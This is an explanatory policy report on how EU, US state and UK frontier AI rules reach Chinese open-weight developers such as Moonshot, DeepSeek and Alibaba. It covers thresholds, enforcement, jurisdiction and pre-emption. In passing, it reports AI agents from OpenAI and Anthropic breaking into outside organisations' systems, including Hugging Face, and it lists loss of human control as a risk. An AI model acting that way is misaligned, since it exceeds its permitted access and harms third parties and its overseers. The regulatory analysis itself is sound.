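If K3 carries systemic risk, Moonshot had to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing it. Under Article 54, the representative must check that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years, answer the AI Office's requests and cooperate with its investigations. A representative who believes that the provider is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The law firm Slaughter and May stresses that the role involves more than receiving mail.

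Article 55 sets out the safeguard duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion.

Lawmakers had in mind a company that keeps control of its model when they wrote these duties, and some of them fit open weights poorly. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until the developer publishes them, because anyone can then download them. Moonshot can detect incidents on its own service, but it learns of misuse on someone else's server only if somebody reports it. Tests before release are still useful, especially if the developer also tests a copy it has trained to do harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

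The duty to reduce risks is the contentious one. The Act does not ban open weights or set a minimum refusal rate. If tests showed that K3 could seriously help an attacker, the Commission could argue that refusal training does not count as mitigation, because users can remove it, and that Moonshot should have kept the weights private. Moonshot could reply that the Act lets providers choose their own measures and that many businesses benefit from the release. The text of Article 55 does not settle this dispute.

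The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, as Article 111 allows. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 qualify, but V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 were released too late. Clifford Chance adds that further training by the original developer generally counts as part of the same model's life unless it involves a new large pre-training run. A developer could therefore improve a model from early 2025 and argue that the new version keeps the 2027 deadline. This option becomes less useful each month because Chinese laboratories regularly train new base models from scratch.

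The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems such as recruitment software but not the duties on newer general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The law states the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show by other means that it meets the duties, and the Commission expects it to report how it intends to do so.

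Only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts their number at 5 to 15 worldwide. The chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
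- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

Signatories write a safety framework that describes how they will judge and limit these risks, and send it to the AI Office with a report on each model. DeepSeek has not signed the Code, although its own policy on withholding weights resembles parts of it.

Open-weight releases also change what the Code requires of companies that did sign. The safety chapter waives its security commitment for any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. Each strong Chinese release therefore reduces the number of closed models that signatories must protect under the Code.

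The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI and the European companies Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters had reported it would in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and all other Chinese developers are absent from the list. They can still sign, because the Code has no deadline.

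It is uncertain how much a company loses by not signing the Code. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, and Clifford Chance says that other providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. But Slaughter and May points out that, under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer therefore gains little from signing unless it expects the Commission to investigate it.

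In a commentary on a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, Zhang suggests another reason for Chinese companies to hold back. She argues that a laboratory signing that code and promoting its open weights in Europe could prompt the Chinese government to restrict export of the weights. About 190 organisations signed the code, and Lenovo was the only Chinese company she found named among them. Laboratories may have the same worry about the general-purpose Code, but she offers no statement from any of them.

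### The Commission's powers

For a year, the duties applied to providers but the Commission could not enforce them. That period ended on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can now use four main powers, each of which depends on something different.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
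| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and answers about compliance | A truthful reply |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, with outside experts if needed | Access to the model |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Control over distribution |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Assets or income within reach |

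Open weights make the second power easier to use. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model but still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can test K3, however, without Moonshot's permission if it has enough hardware. It still needs Moonshot for the training records, which would settle the compute question, and for the results of any tests Moonshot ran before release.

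The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can take a larger share of a small company's turnover. The €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. Z.ai could be fined up to that amount, around 15 per cent of its revenue last year. Its size exempts it from the heaviest American state duties but not from this fine.

### The first requests for information

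The AI Office began with information requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. His firm acts as EU representative for AI developers, so he has direct knowledge of the process and a commercial interest in companies appointing representatives. Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

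One set of requests concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside testers, how they respond to safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

The other set concerned copyright and training data. It went to developers that had not published the required training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

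Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about twenty received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv and Mondaq reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. That figure may be the total for both groups, since an October report by the Swiss news agency AWP, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, says the Commission had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies altogether.

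Virkkunen also confirmed to TVN24 that Chinese companies were among the recipients. She did not say which companies or which questions they received. Moonshot or DeepSeek could have been among the ten, given their models' abilities, but a Chinese company could equally have received only the copyright questions. A request about training data would not show that the Commission considers any Chinese model a systemic risk.

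The public follow-up has concerned American companies. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that both companies had replied. According to people familiar with the matter, the Commission planned formal proceedings against them, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The article mentions no replies from Chinese companies or proceedings against them.

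The Commission had good reason to start with OpenAI and Anthropic, since their agents had attacked real organisations. But both companies had disclosed these incidents themselves, and both reply to the Commission's letters. A developer that publishes little and has no European office is much harder to scrutinise. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups argue that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

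### If a developer does not answer

If Moonshot has no staff or assets in the EU, ignoring a first request for information may carry little risk. Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, for AI systems, companies need not answer a simple request, but providers of general-purpose models can face the full fine for ignoring one. Euractiv instead describes a process in which the Commission sends a second request and can fine a company that ignores both.

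The Commission could collect a fine through member states' courts, which can seize property within their territory. Courts in Beijing have no duty to help. The Commission might also be able to collect any money that European customers owe Moonshot for API use. Otherwise the fine would remain an unpaid debt, which would matter mainly if Moonshot later wanted to open an office or sell cloud services in Europe.

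A withdrawal order would also depend largely on Moonshot's cooperation. Moonshot could block European users from its own service and delete its page on Hugging Face. If it refused, the Commission could ask Hugging Face to remove the weights, which hosts sometimes do. None of these steps would delete copies people had already downloaded or stop someone from uploading one elsewhere.

The Act is particularly weak on modified copies. A person who alters a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission normally takes to mean that it used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Freshfields. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute DeepSeek used for all of V3's training.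 Removing K3's refusals would take a tiny fraction of that. Someone who publishes a version of K3 without its safeguards would therefore normally have no obligations to the AI Office as a provider, though criminal law might still apply.

A Commission order to take K3 off the market could still make it harder to obtain. Many people can use K3 only through a hosting company, and European hosts would probably drop it. This would inconvenience ordinary businesses more than misusers, since businesses obey such orders and a determined attacker could use a host outside the EU.

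Failing to appoint a representative would be another breach for the Commission to punish, but would give it no new means of doing so. Appointing one gives the AI Office a person in Europe whom it can question and who must keep the documents. This has little downside for a developer that intends to comply, but it gives a developer that does not intend to comply a reason to leave the post empty.

If a developer does not respond, the Commission's best option may be to test the weights itself and publish the results. It would not need the developer's cooperation, and European customers could then decide whether they still wanted the model.

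### Companies with business to lose in Europe

Unlike a laboratory with no European presence, Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and runs AliExpress, an online marketplace that the Commission already supervises under a separate law on digital platforms. The German engineering group Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud and built Qwen models into its industrial software, according to Huxiu. Alibaba's annual revenue is well above $100 billion, so a fine could exceed $3 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue. Ignoring the AI Office would also put Alibaba's contracts with customers like Siemens at risk.

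This leverage works best before a release. The Commission could press Alibaba to test its next large Qwen model thoroughly or keep the weights private. It could not make Alibaba retrieve the Qwen models people have already downloaded, or the many models others have derived from them.

Some observers think market access can influence even companies the Commission cannot fine. Zhang describes the EU's demand for Chinese models as conditional. The EU has some 450 million consumers, and a developer that wants lasting business there has to comply. European companies also have reason to ask for compliance, because they need information about a model to meet their own duties for the products they build on it. They can complain to the AI Office if a provider breaks the rules. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* advises European groups on whether the Act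 applies when their Chinese subsidiaries use DeepSeek or Kimi.

European rules sometimes change what a foreign developer does elsewhere. Anthropic introduced watermarks in its models' text worldwide and linked the decision to the AI Act. Slaughter and May suggests cost may also have played a part, because running a separate version for each region takes a lot of computing power. Either way, Anthropic sells access to its models, so it earns money from European customers for as long as it can serve them.

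A Chinese laboratory earns nothing directly when a European company downloads its weights and runs them on its own machines, unless the licence requires payment. The customer already has the model, so it does not need the developer to stay in the market. This independence is much of the attraction, and Zhang reports that European companies became keener on Chinese open weights after the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign access to Anthropic's new models. Cost also matters, and she says that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Customers who save this much may not insist on a safety report that the developer has never published.

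Market pressure therefore mainly affects the services that Chinese companies sell, and has much less effect on the weights they give away. It also depends on the Commission's willingness to restrict models that European businesses use as a backup in case they lose access to American ones. Virkkunen told TVN24 that Europe should speed up work on its own foundation models to avoid depending on Chinese or American ones. Until it has them, a ban on a leading Chinese model would make European companies more dependent on American suppliers.

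## Revenue, compute and business tests in California, New York and Illinois

The AI Act formally covers Moonshot AI and its Chinese competitors, even if the Commission would struggle to enforce it. The American states with frontier AI laws use much narrower definitions, so the same companies probably have no obligations under those laws.

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The three laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI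 Safety Law* (2026) notes, and many of their definitions are identical.

All three state laws mainly require disclosure. A developer subject to the full set of duties must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. No state agency has to approve the plan, and none of the laws lets an official order a model off the market.

### The three statutes compared

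The California provisions below come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the text. The New York provisions come from the amending bill published by the State Senate, and the Illinois provisions come from the General Assembly's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
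|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| What counts towards it | The original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Same | Same |
| Distillation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Revenue threshold for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
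| Link to the state | None stated | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Stated only for the disclosure statement |
| Foreign developers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Exemptions | Where the law conflicts with a federal contract | Academic research at New York universities; the Empire AI consortium | None for any class of developer |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Basic release report; incident reports within 15 days; no false statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | Basic release report; incident reports within 72 hours; no false statements | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
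| Extra duties of large developers | Risk framework; summaries of risk assessments; regular reports on internal use | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum civil penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
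| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the compute threshold. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also have combined revenue above $500 million. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner. A technology group therefore cannot avoid the revenue test by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales.

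None of the statutes has a separate test of doing business in the state, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* addresses its advice to companies that do business in New York. New York's test depends on where the model is. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else for use, modification or copying, so publishing weights counts. A model can also be "operating" in New York because a local company runs a downloaded copy, even if its developer has never had a customer there.

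The safety duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
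- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Hacking by someone who closely directs a model may therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. Most of the evidence about Chinese models concerns hacking, and the state laws would cover only the hacking that models carry out more autonomously.

The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, unless the public source is a foundation model. An American company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that Kimi K3 gives the same one. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the security commitment stops applying to a model once a more capable one is public.

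### Later training, distillation and borrowed models

Because later training counts toward the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer can't avoid the threshold by stopping the main run just below it and doing the rest under another name. Counting later training makes little difference to the Chinese models with published figures. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cross the threshold only if its later training used more than nine times as much compute as its main run.

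Distillation, which means training a new, smaller model on a larger one's answers, is a larger gap. The statutes count the compute used for changes that a developer makes "to a preceding foundation model". That wording does not clearly cover distillation, so the new model's compute count may start at zero.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had no revenue test. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Its definition of a frontier model also included models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. The final version adopted California's definition instead, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and dropped the provision on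 distilled models.

The laws normally do not cover a company that adapts someone else's model. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so an American firm that fine-tunes K3 for a few thousand dollars does not qualify. Illinois's definition is shorter and less explicit on this point, though a court would probably read it the same way. Companies that only host or license other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So when a Chinese developer is out of scope, the American company that serves its model does not take on the duties the developer would have had.

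### Four developers under the tests

| Developer | Above 10^26 FLOP? | Revenue above $500 million? | Duties | Test that releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Almost certainly | Yes | All | None |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Yes | All or none, depending on compute | Possibly compute |
| DeepSeek or Moonshot | Probably not | Unknown | None | Compute |
| Invented offshore laboratory | Yes, 3 × 10^26 | No, $80 million | Basic duties, with no civil penalty | Revenue, from the heavier duties |

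Legislators had developers like OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. California already requires the two companies to publish their frameworks and summarise their risk assessments at each major release. In 2027 they must also file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and in 2028 Illinois will require them to hire an auditor in which they have no financial interest.

Even these companies have duties only for models above the threshold. OpenAI has said that training the larger version of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the training used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. OpenAI could therefore release a similar model today without publishing a transparency report, even though it could not recall the weights after release.

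Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so whether it has duties depends on its compute. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large general-purpose model whose weights it published in 2025, has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. To cross the American threshold on the same amount of data, a model would need about 460 billion active parameters, more than four times as many as K3. Alibaba has not published active parameter counts for its largest closed models. If one of them crossed the threshold, Alibaba would have all of the duties, where it would otherwise have none.

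DeepSeek and Moonshot are out of scope because they have used too little compute to train their models. Moonshot's K3 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Neither company qualifies as an ordinary frontier developer, so neither has to publish a report when it releases a model or report incidents to any state.

The revenue test is harder to apply to these two, because neither publishes accounts the way the listed company Z.ai does. Press estimates for private AI companies often multiply one good month's revenue by twelve, but the statutes count what a company received in the previous calendar year.

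DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, the hedge fund from which DeepSeek grew, so the fund's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total. A large fund can earn hundreds of millions of dollars in fees in a good year. DeepSeek could therefore be a large company under these laws even though it gives its best models away.

The invented laboratory shows the effect of the revenue test alone. With 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it is a frontier developer in California and Illinois, and also in New York if its model is available there. It must publish a report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. It does not have to test whether the model can help build a weapon. It must report the incident if the model contributes to a catastrophe, and it must not make misleading statements about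 catastrophic risk.

These duties are almost unenforceable. All three statutes reserve civil penalties for large frontier developers, so an attorney general could not collect one from the laboratory for publishing nothing. A whistleblower could still sue it in California for retaliation. California's attorney general might also sue under the state's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices.

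Such a laboratory is plausible. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $400 million. A laboratory with $80 million in revenue would need investors or a government to pay for it. Money from minority investors is not revenue and does not make them affiliates. A foreign government that controlled the laboratory might not count as an affiliate either, because New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. New York's original test of $100 million in computing costs would have covered this laboratory regardless of who paid.

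### The case for the two tests and the objections

California's legislature said in the statute that it wanted a law that would warn of serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute test identifies the advanced systems, and the revenue test keeps the burden off smaller companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the definitions as targeting a select set of developers.

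McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the compute figure to Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in 2023, which used the same threshold for reports to the federal government. Compute is a practical test for legislators because a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities needs a finished model and some agreement about what to measure. Training costs also rise with compute, so a university or start-up is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

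Compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capability because developers keep getting more out of each operation. CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, although V4-Pro used roughly a tenth of the compute threshold in the state laws. A threshold low enough to include V4-Pro would also cover many models that pose little danger, and a more efficient successor could soon fall below it too.

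Defenders of the threshold can reply that new dangers tend to appear first in models above it. If OpenAI must disclose in January that its new model can help someone make a pathogen, everyone has some warning that an open model may be able to do the same by summer. This is a reasonable argument for a disclosure law, but a weaker argument for relying on safeguards to keep the ability from misusers, because the open model will have no safeguards.

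Compute is also hard for outsiders to check. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify them. Outsiders can estimate the compute for V4-Pro only because DeepSeek published the inputs. Z.ai did not publish them for GLM-5.2, and the three statutes have no equivalent of the Commission's power to demand them.

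Legislators had an obvious reason to add a revenue test. A company with half a billion dollars in sales can afford to write a risk framework, assess each model and pay an auditor. The test also uses a number that most companies already calculate.

Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up much of the income it could have earned from them, along with any lasting control over how people use the model. The test therefore favours the developers whose safeguards are easiest to remove. It also exempts well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell yet. The delay of up to a year is a smaller problem, but it matters because an AI company's sales can multiply within months.

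Under the revenue test, smaller frontier developers keep only the basic duties, which include no safety test and carry no penalty. This weakens supporters' possible argument that the revenue test releases nobody entirely. The legislature seems to have seen the weakness, since it acknowledges in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that this may require further legislation.

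For the Chinese laboratories, changing either test alone would achieve little. If California abolished the revenue test, DeepSeek and Moonshot would still be below the compute threshold. If the state instead lowered the compute threshold to the EU's 10^25 FLOP and kept the revenue test, Moonshot would probably become a frontier developer, but like the invented laboratory it would have duties without penalties unless it earned more than $500 million.

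### Suing a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou

Even if a state amended its law and penalties to cover Moonshot, the attorney general would have to sue, and the court would need jurisdiction over a company based outside the United States. The US Constitution's due process guarantee requires the claim to relate to something the company deliberately did in or towards the state.

The Supreme Court has not decided how this applies to a free download. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English manufacturer's machine had injured a worker in New Jersey. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor without targeting the state, and the Court held that New Jersey could not hear the case. Moonshot could similarly argue that it offers K3 to the whole world without targeting any state.

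A more recent decision, *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), helps the states. A federal appeals court let a Californian sue a Canadian payments company in California over data it had taken from his phone, even though the company treated users the same everywhere. State courts do not have to follow that ruling, but California's could find it persuasive.

Paying customers in a state would make jurisdiction much easier to establish than downloads would. If Moonshot signed one of its reseller agreements with a San Francisco company, it would be deliberately linking itself to California. A developer that only uploaded weights and sold nothing would have a stronger defence, so giving a model away also helps a developer contest jurisdiction.

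The state must also deliver the legal papers. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on sending court documents abroad, and objects to service by mail. The attorney general would have to send translated papers to the Chinese Ministry of Justice, which can take many months and can refuse requests it considers a threat to China's sovereignty or security. If China never confirms delivery despite the state's reasonable efforts, the treaty allows an American court to enter a default judgment after at least six months.

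Alibaba would be easier to serve because its shares trade in New York and it has American subsidiaries. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the treaty does not apply when state law lets a plaintiff serve a foreign company through a subsidiary in the United States. New York and Illinois could have made every developer easier to serve by requiring an agent in the state to accept lawsuits. The disclosure statements they require must list the developer's addresses, its main owners and contacts who will answer the regulator's questions, but not such an agent, and a developer that ignores the law will not file a statement anyway.

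If the state won, it would still have to collect the penalty. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments, but courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's penalties. The state could look for bank accounts in the United States, or for money that American customers owe the developer. Even a fully collected $1 million penalty would be at most 0.001 per cent of Alibaba's annual revenue, whereas the Commission's maximum fine for Alibaba could exceed $3 billion. A developer that fails to file a disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of unpaid fees.

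### Constitutional limits on reaching outside the state

Moonshot could also argue that California has no authority to regulate how a company in Beijing tests its models. American companies have made similar arguments under the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade among the states and with foreign nations.

The leading case on state sales rules that affect out-of-state producers is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was, and almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The farmers argued that the ban in effect controlled farming elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that this effect alone does not make a state law invalid. A state may set conditions for what companies sell there, even if producers in other states must change their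 methods to meet them.

New York's law fits this reasoning fairly well because it applies only to models with a connection to New York. SB 53 is more open to legal challenge. It requires large developers to send California regular summaries of risks from their internal use of frontier models. Read literally, this covers a model that Alibaba has trained in China, uses only there and has never offered to a Californian. The Court in *Ross* distinguished the pork ban from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. California's courts also presume that a statute does not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly says so. They would probably read SB 53 as requiring some link to California, which would save the law but make it narrower than its wording.

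*Ross* was about trade between American states, but a case against a Chinese developer would also raise the problem of state interference in foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law that made insurers disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, because it interfered with the president's diplomacy on Nazi-era claims. SB 53 is also a disclosure law that takes account of foreign affiliates. It is safer because it singles out no country, but a president negotiating with China over AI could object if California began making its own demands of Chinese laboratories.

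### Whom the states have pursued

No state is known to have used its frontier AI law against a foreign developer. Two of the three laws are not yet in force, and the third does not appear to cover any Chinese company with published compute figures.

States have been very active against OpenAI, mostly under older laws. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed it (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). The coalition had already written to five American companies (OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI) to demand safeguards for vulnerable users. In October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts over risks to children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

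California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety and calls the company a public nuisance. The article mentions no claim under SB 53. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. It can seek those remedies under older law, while SB 53 provides only for penalties of up to $1 million. The break-in also may not have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, since most categories in that definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

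The few actions states have taken against Chinese developers have concerned other subjects. In February 2025, Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation of DeepSeek under the state's privacy law. He also demanded documents from Apple and Google, which offered DeepSeek's app in their stores and were much easier to reach than DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

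The states may lose some of their power to close these gaps, because federal law pre-empts, or overrides, conflicting state law. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of the beginning of December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding the three statutes.

President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state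 AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a milder one before any court had ruled.

Congress has much clearer authority to override the states, but its members disagree about whether to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would have overridden such laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

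Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it would leave out the same Chinese laboratories as the state laws. It would also bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If courts applied this ban to developers below the threshold, no state could extend its disclosure rules to K3, which the federal law would not cover either.

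Trahan proposed a different approach on 19 November. Under her outline, the federal law would set minimum protections, and states could keep or pass stronger ones. Illinois could then keep its audits, and California could probably lower its compute threshold. She has not released the full text.

The politics favour the states more than they did a year ago. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may act faster than Congress. Industry still wants a single national standard. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year override in the House bill because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according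 to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

Fiefia and the industry are closer on catastrophic risk than this suggests. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division in November, in which the federal government would oversee risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that division, the federal government would be responsible for addressing the misuse of a Chinese open-weight model.

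A federal law would also be easier to use against a company in Beijing such as Moonshot. In a case under federal law, a court can often add together a foreign company's dealings across the country, even if no single state could claim jurisdiction, so Moonshot's customers in Texas, New York and California would all count. But Congress would first have to write a law that covers Moonshot, and a threshold of 10^26 operations probably does not.

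## The United Kingdom without a frontier AI statute

At the start of December 2026, no law in force in the United Kingdom specifically required frontier developers to assess or limit the misuse of their models. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill to change this. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. For now, neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek has to show an official a safety test before releasing a model in Britain, so their legal positions there are much the same.

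*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added to the pressure on ministers with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report listing ten gaps in British safeguards. The gaps include the lack of a statutory power to demand access to a model, the lack of a power to stop an unsafe one, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases.

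A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Under the bill, a new regulator could pause risky training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. These powers are suited to regulating a company that sells access to a model on its own servers. To stop Moonshot AI from publishing a model's weights, the regulator would have to act before the upload, against a company in Beijing that may have no British business to lose.

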